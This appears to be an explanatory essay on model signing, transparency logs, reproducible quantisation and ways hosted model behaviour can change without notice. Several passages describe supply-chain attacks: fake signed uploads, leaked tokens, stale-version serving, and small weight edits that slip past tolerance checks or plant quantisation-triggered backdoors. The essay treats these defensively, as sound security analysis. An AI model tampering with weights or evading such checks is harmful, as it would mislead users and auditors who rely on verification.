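# Signed Model Releases, Public Logs of Weights and Reproducible Training as Commitments About Model Updates

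## Weights, hashes, signatures and two meanings of commitment

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and software agents consists of a program and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The provider, meaning the organisation that releases the model or runs it for customers, can replace the weights at any time without changing the model's name, and outsiders often have no reliable way to tell. Software distributors face a similar problem, and three of their practices can also be applied to models. A provider can sign the weights it releases, record each version in a public list that only grows, and train in a way that lets others repeat the computation and get the same result. Each practice provides evidence about weights that already exist. A harder question is whether the three together let a provider commit in advance to when and how its weights will change.

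### Weights, snapshots and the serving stack

During training, a computer adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's outputs score well on the task its developers set. The trained weights are ordinary data stored in large but ordinary files. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues measured the complete file sets of several public models in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), including Google's gemma-2b at about 14 GB and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B at about 2,276 GB.

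A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, which the provider serves or releases under a version name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the name claude-sonnet-4-6 stands for a single snapshot, and the company ships any updated version under a new name. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot but that the provider can later point at another one. Anthropic's older alias claude-sonnet-4-5 leads to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI's *Changelog* has a similar case from July 2026, in which requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A customer who calls a model by its alias may therefore receive new weights without having changed anything.

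A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't, because the provider also controls the serving stack. The serving stack is everything else that shapes the output: the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the router that directs each request, the sampling settings that govern the random choice of the next word, and any filters. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but says that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's promise in 2023 seems to have been broader. In the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user quotes the company as saying of each pinned model that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Read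 literally, that covers the serving stack as well as the weights, which makes the promise much harder to keep.

How much an outsider can check depends first on who holds the weight files. The publisher of a downloadable model uploads the weights to a public site, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where anyone can copy them. The user then has the exact bytes, and the publisher cannot later change that copy. With a hosted model, such as the Claude and GPT models mentioned above, the weights stay on machines that the provider controls, and customers send in text and get text back. They cannot inspect the weights, so Claude customers have to take Anthropic's word that it keeps its promise about model IDs.

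### Hashes and signatures

Comparing two copies of a 2,000 GB model byte by byte takes a long time and requires both copies in one place. A cryptographic hash function makes this unnecessary by reducing a file of almost any size to a short string of fixed length, the digest, which serves as the file's fingerprint. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, specifies a family of such functions. One of them, SHA-256, accepts any input shorter than 2<sup>64</sup> bits, about a million times the size of Llama-3.1-405B, and returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters.

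NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given digest, or to find two different files that produce the same digest (a collision). Collisions must exist, since there are far more possible files than possible digests, but nobody has a practical way to find one for SHA-256. Two people who compute the same SHA-256 digest can therefore safely conclude that they hold the same file.

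Comparing digests shows whether the files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters. If a provider changes one weight in its last decimal place, the new digest will look as unrelated to the old one as it would after a complete retraining.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file, which a digest alone does not. The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and runs a signing algorithm on the digest and the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who receives the file and the signature recomputes the digest with the same hash function, then runs a verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the file and it has not changed since.

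NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) names a further benefit, non-repudiation. The recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, and the signatory cannot easily disown it. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

A provider can sign a set of weights in this way, and it can also sign a page of text that contains a promise. The signed page would prove that the provider made the promise, but not that the provider will keep it, so the word "commitment" becomes confusing here.

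### Two meanings of "commitment"

Cryptographers use the word for a way of fixing a value that already exists. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box. The sender puts a value inside, locks the box and hands it over. The receiver cannot see the value, a property called hiding, and the sender can no longer swap it for another, a property called binding. Later the sender supplies the key and the receiver looks inside. A common construction uses a hash function H:

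C = H(value, random string)

The sender publishes C and later opens the commitment by revealing the value and the random string. Anyone can then recompute C and check that it matches. The commitment is binding because collisions are hard to find, and a second value that opened the same C would be a collision.

The random string keeps the committed value hidden. Halevi and Micali point out in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* that a receiver who holds the bare digest of a value can test guesses by hashing each one and comparing the result with the digest. Suppose a provider wants to commit in secret to the date of its next update and publishes only H(date). A laptop can try all 365 dates in a year in an instant. Hashing the date together with a long random string leaves too many candidates to try. Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU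 state that, in general, a bare digest is binding whether or not the value looks random, but hides the value only if it does.

The danger is smaller for weights. Nobody outside the company can guess a complete set of unreleased weights, so a bare digest conceals them well enough in practice. Outsiders can still tell when two digests belong to the same weights, which is usually what they want to know. If a provider was quietly serving an unmodified public model, anyone could also discover this by hashing the public files and finding the match.

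Rotem puts numbers on both properties, in an idealised setting that treats H as a truly random function. Let the random string and the digest each have λ bits, and let an attacker evaluate H at most q times. The attacker can tell which of two values lies inside C with probability at most

1/2 + q / (2<sup>λ</sup> − q),

where 1/2 is blind guessing, and can find two different openings for one C with probability at most

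(q² + 1) / 2<sup>λ</sup>.

For λ = 256 and 2<sup>100</sup> evaluations, the second figure is roughly one in 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Real hash functions are not random functions, and Halevi and Micali warn that collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding, since a collision-resistant function might still leak some bits of its input. They give a slightly more elaborate scheme that avoids this problem. The problem matters less for commitments about model updates, which rely mainly on binding.

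The other meaning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A strategic commitment restricts one's own later choices, or attaches a penalty to some of them, to change what other people expect. The stock example is a general who burns the bridge behind his own army so that the enemy can see his troops can no longer retreat. A firm makes a milder commitment when it deposits money that it will forfeit if it breaks a contract. A bare statement of intent meets neither of the two conditions for such a commitment: others must be able to observe the restriction, and when the moment comes, keeping to the course must be either the only option left or the best one for the committed party.

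Publishing a digest of a model's weights is a commitment in the cryptographic sense but not in the strategic sense, because it fixes which weights the provider meant without restricting what the provider does later. Suppose that on 1 April a provider publishes C = H(W₁, r), where W₁ is the set of weights it currently serves and r is a random string. In May it trains new weights W₂ and serves them under the old name. C still opens only to W₁. Binding would break only if the provider could open C to W₂, and the provider has no reason to try, since it can publish a second, equally accurate digest for W₂ or publish nothing.

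Hashing a plan does not help much. If a provider commits to the sentence "we will update on 1 August" and opens the commitment in September, it proves only that it wrote the sentence. A provider that has already trained its next weights can do somewhat better by publishing their digest now, so that outsiders can later confirm that the update was the one it had prepared. But it can still release something else, and it cannot hash weights it has not yet trained.

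The same limit applies to signatures. When Meiklejohn and colleagues describe model signing as "committing model publishers to their intent to publish a specific version", they use "committing" in its cryptographic sense. The publisher is bound to a specific file but can still publish a different one later.

A digest makes a strategic commitment more precise. If a provider promises "We will not change the model", people can argue about what the model was, whereas "Until 1 July we will serve only weights with this digest" is either true or false. The promise begins to be credible, meaning that others have grounds to expect the provider to keep it, if outsiders can find out when it is broken and the provider loses something when they do, but the digest itself provides neither of these conditions.

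### A supply agreement that depends on the weights

Suppose a manufacturer buys its packaging through a software agent. On 1 April the agent makes a six-month supply agreement with a supplier's agent, which runs on a model hosted by a provider. The agreement fixes quantities and a price formula, but leaves the two agents to deal with rush orders, shortages and claims for late delivery as they arise. The provider is not a party to the agreement, but it has publicly promised to keep the model's weights unchanged until 1 July, and then to change them only after 30 days' notice and by a stated procedure.

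The buyer cares because it chose this supplier partly on the results of trials. Before signing, it tested how the supplier's agent shared out scarce stock, whether the agent accepted valid claims without dispute, and whether it kept the buyer's sales forecasts confidential. Those trials are evidence about one set of weights. New weights under the same name might lead the agent to read a clause more narrowly or bargain harder under the same agreement. This could happen unintentionally if the provider retrained the model to write better code and changed how it negotiates as a side effect. The buyer has more to fear if somebody stands to gain from the change, for example if the supplier is a large customer of the provider and has asked for a tougher negotiator.

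Until 1 July, the buyer can keep relying on its trials as far as the weights are concerned. After that date, the notice period gives it a month to repeat the trials, renegotiate or find another supplier, if it can get the new weights in time. The stated procedure should indicate roughly what kind of change to expect.

Promises about updates can take five forms, two of which the provider in this example has not offered:

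- Freeze: the weights stay the same until a stated date.
- Notice: the provider announces a change a stated number of days before making it.
- Disclosure of every change: the provider never changes the weights without making a public record of it.
- Limits on the procedure: new weights come only from a process that the provider described beforehand.
- Retention: the provider keeps the old weights, so that someone can examine or run them later.

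Providers already make some promises of this sort. Anthropic keeps the model behind each model ID unchanged for as long as the ID exists. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods for retiring models: six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, except where safety or compliance requires faster action. On 11 June 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced it would remove the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December.

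That is notice of a withdrawal, which customers would discover anyway when their requests began to fail. The buyer in the example needs warning when the weights change behind a model name that still works. Withdrawal is more relevant to retention. After the shutdown date, a customer cannot rerun its old trials on the snapshot, even if OpenAI still has the files, unless it has arranged dedicated capacity with OpenAI, which the company offers in some cases.

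## What a signature on model weights proves

Publishers of downloadable models now have a common format for digests and signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, OMS, which the group settled in June. OMS works with several kinds of key, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a set of public services for signing software.

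### From a folder of files to a signature

A released model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. The publisher therefore signs one list that covers the whole folder. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the procedure with Sigstore, most of which the software carries out by itself:

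1. The software computes a digest of every file. It splits a very large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, of 1 GB each by default, and computes H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), where ‖ means joining the digests end to end. Several processors can then work on the same file at once.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and digest of each file in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
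3. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms who logged in. The software generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to this identity. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
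4. The software signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public list that only grows. Rekor returns a proof that it has recorded the entry. The publisher no longer needs the private key and can delete it.
6. The publisher uploads the model together with one small extra file that holds the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log. The model's own files stay as they were.

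To check the model, a user gives the software the folder, the signature file, the identity that should have signed the model and the identity provider that should have confirmed that identity. The software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to that identity, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. It then hashes the files again and compares each digest with the one in the manifest, and the check fails if a single byte differs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the check still works long after the certificate has expired, because the proof from the log comes with the model.

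The user has to know which identity to expect. Anyone with a login can obtain a certificate from Fulcio, so an attacker can upload a fake copy of a well-known model and validly sign it under their own name. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that people have already uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that suggest a reputable organisation. A signature protects against this only if the user checks the signer against a name from a reliable source. IBM, for instance, tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service.

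### Keyless signing and long-lived keys

Developers call the Sigstore procedure "keyless" signing, although it does use a key, which the publisher never has to store. In the older arrangement, a publisher keeps one private key for months or years and publishes a certificate with the matching public key. NVIDIA takes a similar approach. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download the company's public certificate from its server and use it to check every model in the company's catalogue.

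The main argument for keyless signing is that people look after keys badly. Google, which helped develop the software, says that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. The history of the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, gives this some support. It used to let authors upload signatures made with their own keys, but few did, and users could not verify a significant portion of those signatures. The maintainers later withdrew the feature. The burden of managing keys may not fully explain why so few authors signed, though, since they also have little reason to sign if hardly anyone checks.

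A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign models until the publisher withdraws the key and users hear about it. With keyless signing, Fulcio certifies a key for only ten minutes, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. But anyone who can log in as the publisher can get a new certificate, and so could anyone who took control of Fulcio or the identity provider. The transparency log is the defence against this. In Sigstore's example, a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, and the company can find the signature's public entry if it monitors the log.

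The advantages of a long-lived key are that the publisher does not depend on outside services or have to announce each signing in public. A large company with its own security staff may reasonably prefer this, especially if it keeps the key in a dedicated hardware device. The OpenSSF software supports such devices in a later release, *model-signing 1.1.1*. The drawback for outsiders is that a publisher can use a long-lived key without leaving any public trace.

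### The cost of hashing a large model

Meiklejohn and colleagues tested whether signing is practical for the largest open models. On their most powerful machine, with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, saving a 1 TB file took 4,151 seconds, or 69 minutes. Hashing it took 800 seconds, which is 19% of the time needed to save it. They also hashed and signed nine public models, including these four:

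| Model | Size of all files (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 | 158 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Mixtral-8x22B is about nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B but took 150 times as long to hash. Only the smaller model fits in the machine's memory, so hashing the larger one is limited by the speed of the disk. A faster hash function would therefore do little to speed up the largest models. Signing added less than a second in every case, most of it spent contacting the log. Verification added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing, because it happens entirely on the user's machine.

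Half an hour of hashing is trivial for a publisher compared with training Llama-3.1-405B. It is a bigger burden for users who follow OpenSSF's advice to check the signature each time they use the model. A company that starts many copies of a model every day would have to either hash the whole model each time or check it once and trust its own storage afterwards.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, tried to make frequent checks faster by hashing the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. This is also safer, because it checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory and would catch any changes made to the files on disk since the last check. With the hash function SHA3, their system was up to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a central processor. On the same GPU, the speedup was between 1.1 and 30 times with SHA-256, which many central processors have special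 instructions for.

Those figures probably overstate the benefit for large models. Gan and Ghodsi compared their system with software that hashes a model sequentially, which they report took up to 26 seconds on their largest model, GPT2-XL (under 9 GB). Meiklejohn and colleagues split the work among many processors and hashed the 14 GB of gemma-2b in under a second, though on a different machine. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights, about 250 times fewer than Llama-3.1-405B, which would not fit on the 48 GB GPU used in most of the tests.

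### Who signs models

Few publishers used Hugging Face's first signing feature, which let them sign each upload with a key they managed themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite found that fewer than 2% of the site's models used it. Those studies came before OMS, so they are weak evidence of how many publishers sign now.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that by July 2026 the company was using the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that a software agent can load. IBM signs its Granite models with the keyless method, but in April 2026 it still called the feature experimental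 and warned that changes to it might break existing tools.

Model hubs could quickly increase the number of signed models by signing on behalf of their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The paper presents the prototype as a blueprint for other hubs, so it is not evidence that models on Kaggle are generally signed.

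All these publishers distribute files. It is unclear whether any laboratory that keeps its weights private publishes digests of them. An Anthropic employee co-chairs the technical steering committee of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body that recommends OMS, but that does not show that Anthropic publishes digests of Claude's weights. Such a laboratory has less reason to publish them, since its customers receive only text and have no files to hash. A published digest could still be useful to customers later, because an auditor with access to the laboratory's machines could compare it with the files there.

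*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending signatures to hosted models. The provider would sign a series of records covering the training data, the weights, any quantised copy (one stored at lower numerical precision) and the deployment, each containing the digest of the record before it. The provider would then sign every reply to a customer and include the digest of the weights that supposedly produced it. A customer could see at once if the digest changed. But the provider writes the digest itself, so a dishonest provider could change the weights and keep sending the old digest, unless something outside its control tied the signing key to the weights in use. Sharif's proposal allows hardware evidence to be used for this.

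The proposal is a draft with no official standing. One person submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its stated goal is to become a formal standard, but its opening page says to cite it only as work in progress, and it carried an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

### What a successful check establishes

When the check succeeds, the user knows that someone who controlled a particular identity or key approved exactly these bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) expresses this claim as "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A". This is useful because most users get models through an intermediary, such as a hub. Neither the hub nor an attacker who has broken into it can alter the files without making the check fail.

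The signer need not be the organization that trained the model. The worked example in NVIDIA's instructions is Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta trained. A successful check shows that NVIDIA approved the copy in its catalogue. To know whether Meta released the same weights, a user has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files with Meta's.

The signature also doesn't show that the model is safe or works well. If a publisher trains a model to give false answers on one topic and then signs it, the check succeeds, as it should. A publisher can also sign a claim about the model, such as a benchmark score, but the signature proves only that the publisher made the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this limit. It leaves users to decide whom to trust, and to trust a publisher less after catching it in a false claim, so its approach works only for claims that somebody eventually tests.

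An honest publisher can sign a harmful model without knowing it. In 2024, ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model, and a signature added after such interference would still be valid. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so its signature would also cover any change an insider made between training and publication. The Coalition recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which would expose a change made in between. Neither signature would reveal poisoned training data or sabotage during training. Google says its case for signing assumes a trustworthy training system.

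A thief who steals a publisher's identity can produce signatures that pass every check. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let an attacker upload models in other people's names. If the publisher signs with a separate company login, the attacker also needs that login to produce a valid signature. It is most convenient to have the hub sign automatically for whoever uploads, as in the Kaggle prototype, but then the stolen token may be enough. The real publisher could find the unexpected entry in the log, but users may have downloaded the model by then.

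The publisher's own conduct matters more for promises about updates. Suppose the provider in the supply agreement also offers its weights for download, and promises that version 2.0 will stay the same until 1 July. It signs one folder as version 2.0 in April and a different one, under the same name, in May. Both signatures are genuine, so a user who has only one of the folders gets a successful check and doesn't learn that the other exists.

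Public logging can help expose a provider that signs different models for two users as the same version, but it doesn't prevent this, so Google's claim that any user would get exactly the same model is too strong. Rekor records both signatures, and each user receives a valid proof that their own entry is in the log. Somebody has to find the two entries and realise that they concern the same version. That may be difficult, because an identity that signs twice may have released two models, and in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed the model version among the details to be added to the format. If the two users compare files, the signatures are good evidence that the provider approved both. If the provider uses a long-lived key and no log, such a comparison may be the only way to discover that the models differ.

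A hub can also mislead users without altering anything, by choosing which signed version to provide. If the publisher releases version 2.1 to fix a fault in 2.0, a compromised hub can keep offering 2.0 as the latest. The old signature is still valid, and the check allows for its expired certificate. The verification commands that Maruseac and colleagues give do not let the user specify the expected version. In NVIDIA's catalogue, a version tag determines which files and signature the user downloads, but the check needs only those files, the signature and the certificate. The tag in NVIDIA's example, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", also does not indicate the release order.

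With signed version numbers, a user who had already seen 2.1 could refuse 2.0. Sigstore's log also helps by showing which of two models the publisher signed first. Neither would let a user who has only version 2.0 find out that 2.1 exists. In some software update systems, the publisher signs a new statement of the current version every day or so, with an expiry date, so a hub can't pass off an old version as current for long. But a dishonest publisher could sign a different statement for each user. A signature alone therefore doesn't show the order of versions or whether others exist. To rule out other versions, users need a complete list of the publisher's releases and a way to confirm that everyone sees the same list.

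## What counts as the same model

Before a provider can promise to keep a model unchanged, it needs a test of whether two models are the same. There are three plausible tests:

- Identical bytes: the files of both models have the same digests.
- Identical outputs: both models return the same output whenever they receive the same input.
- Tolerance: the behaviour of the two models differs by less than a stated amount.

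To compare outputs, a tester first has to remove the randomness in how a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), usually by setting the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable one. Nobody can test every input, so matching outputs on a sample are evidence, but not proof, that the outputs would match on the rest.

For a tolerance, someone has to choose a set of tasks, a way of scoring the answers and a limit ε. If S(A) and S(B) are the average scores of models A and B, the models count as the same when

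|S(A) − S(B)| < ε.

Whether two models count as the same depends on the tasks used to compare them. In the supply agreement described earlier, new weights might match the old ones on a coding test but reject twice as many valid claims for late delivery.

### Where the tests disagree

Model files that are identical byte for byte can still produce different outputs from the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

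The replies differed because the server's workload changed, even though the weights stayed the same. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When the company used software that keeps the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this software increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. Fixing the order also doesn't ensure that different machines produce the same replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that responses can also change with the number of GPUs and the GPU version.

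Different bytes can also produce identical outputs. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) found that two types of processor stored blocks of zeros in a compressed model with different codes. Both codes decode to zero, so the weights are numerically equal even though the digests differ.

A tolerance test should pass in both cases, as long as the scoring ignores harmless differences such as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. But it can also pass when a model has changed in a way the test's tasks don't cover.

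### Quantised copies break the signed chain

Many users never run the weights that the publisher signed. The full-precision model often needs more memory than a personal computer has, so they download a quantised copy, commonly in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Someone other than the publisher usually makes this copy. The publisher's signature covers the original weights, W, but the user runs a different file, Q, with a different digest. If the maker of the copy signs Q, the user learns who made it, but not whether they made it faithfully from W.

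The user could find out by quantising W again and comparing the results, but only if they knew everything that went into Q. Liu and Tsai write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the quantisation procedure and its inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights;
- θ, the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model;
- C, the calibration data, here a file of statistics about which weights matter most, which the maker computes by running the model on sample text;
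- M, the other components, such as the tokenizer and the template that formats a conversation;
- E, the environment, meaning the release of the quantisation program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the floating-point settings.

The choice of compiler can change the stored weights. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight. A 4-bit code, for example, has 16 possible values. Multiplying the code by the scale roughly recovers the weight. In many formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some compilers use contraction, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can lead the search to a different scale, which also changes some of the codes in the block.

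Liu and Tsai checked whether users could repeat the process in practice. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no GGUF weight file. For each of the other 198, they examined the header of one representative file and the model card, the page that describes the model. Their protocol required the weights and calibration data to be obtainable, and the program release and build environment to be recorded. None of the 198 met it. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting.

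The sources were much easier to find. For 148 repositories, or 75%, an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data. This is an upper bound because it includes repositories where the only available weights are those of the base model they name. For a fine-tuned model, those are its parent's weights, not its own. If the repository itself has to supply the full-precision weights, the number falls to 111.

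The zero reflects what makers record, and Liu and Tsai distinguish "not recorded" from "not reproducible". GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai had not established that the environment affects the result. A user can sometimes reproduce a file without a record by guessing the build environment and checking whether the output matches.

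They tried to reproduce files from four repositories of Qwen models, all by one maker who discloses more than most. Each repository supplied two files, one mostly 4-bit and one mostly 8-bit. The table shows how many of the eight files they reproduced bit for bit on x86, the usual processor type in servers, and on arm64, which Apple's recent computers use.

| Information used | Matches on x86 | Matches on arm64 |
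|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files, standard recipe | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, with the maker's actual recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, with contraction also turned off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model cards lacked two details, the full recipe and the contraction setting. A card might give the recipe only as "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit preset, even though the maker had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. A user can read these choices from the finished file's header but can't reproduce them with the standard preset. The contraction setting made no difference on x86 for the recent releases because the default build there already leaves contraction off.

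One file failed on both processor types. It came from an older release that is tailored to the machine that compiles it, and none of the six builds Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file. Two more files failed on arm64 only because of the blocks of zeros. The comparison covered the weights but not the metadata, where the program writes details such as the location of the calibration file on the maker's computer.

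A separate test isolated the compiler setting. With default builds, the two processor types produced different bytes in three of four formats, and turning contraction off made all four agree. In a comparison using one model with 1.5 billion weights, one format and one collection of text, turning it off raised perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from zero. In September 2026, contraction was still not turned off by default.

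Liu and Tsai recomputed one calibration file from the text that its maker had linked to, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. The maker therefore has to publish the calibration file itself and include the file's digest in whatever it signs.

These results cover llama.cpp on ordinary processors, mostly with Qwen models. The one IBM Granite model tested behaved similarly. Methods that quantise on GPUs may be harder to repeat. An exact match shows only that the maker followed the procedure. If W contains a backdoor designed to appear after quantisation, an honest repetition reproduces it.

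A user who cannot get an exact match might accept a close one, but that leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, evenly spread changes to the 1.5-billion-weight model could pass as ordinary variation between environments. They also made small changes to the weights for a single chosen word, which led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This kind of change worked on two of three prompts, and none of their statistical checks detected it. A model's weights can therefore stay within an accepted tolerance while its behaviour changes.

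A hosted provider faces the same gap if it publishes the digest of its full-precision weights but serves a quantised copy. An auditor who hashes the files on the server would get a different digest, and could not tell from it whether the provider had quantised the promised weights or replaced them with different ones.

### Changing the behaviour without changing the weights

A digest of the right files still does not cover the serving stack. A provider can rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, in which the company added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days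 after releasing it.

Anthropic had already made the tool worse with two other changes that spring. In March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Customers who called the same models directly were unaffected. One user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match that account. Her work suggests that a heavy user with good records can notice a change that the provider's tests miss.

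A provider can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it trains separately and loads alongside the original ones. An adapter could make the supplier's agent bargain harder without changing the original files' digests. Quantising the weights to lower precision each time they are loaded can also change the model's behaviour while leaving the signed files on disk intact. In both cases, the model computes with different numbers from those in the signed files.

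Rerouting sends some requests to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged biology requests in its apps now go to Opus 5. The answers users get to such questions under the name Fable 5 may therefore have changed without any change to Fable 5's weights.

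Users can at least see this kind of rerouting, because the apps display a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, rerouting is optional for customers who call the model from their own software, and each response includes the name of the model that answered. If these customers choose the default routing, Anthropic selects the replacement model and can change it later. Once a conversation has moved to the replacement, later requests may go straight to that model for about an hour.

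Anthropic was less open about another of Fable 5's safeguards. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in the model's documentation about measures that made it worse at helping to develop advanced language models. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these measures visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Until then, a customer could have received weaker help without knowing that a safeguard was responsible.

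Providers also sell one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model with different safeguards. If their weight files are identical, both products would have the same digest, even though only one refuses certain cybersecurity tasks.

### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the clearest example of a hosted model getting worse by accident. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. The company opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three overlapping bugs.

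The first began on 5 August, when the router sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread its workload greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected far more than others, because the router tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected.

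The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was a sampling bug. Anthropic rewrote the code that selects the next token, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. After the model calculated its probabilities, a shortcut for finding the highest ones sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The failure depended on details such as batch size, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, thought it probably affected Opus 3, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The account dates the change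 to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

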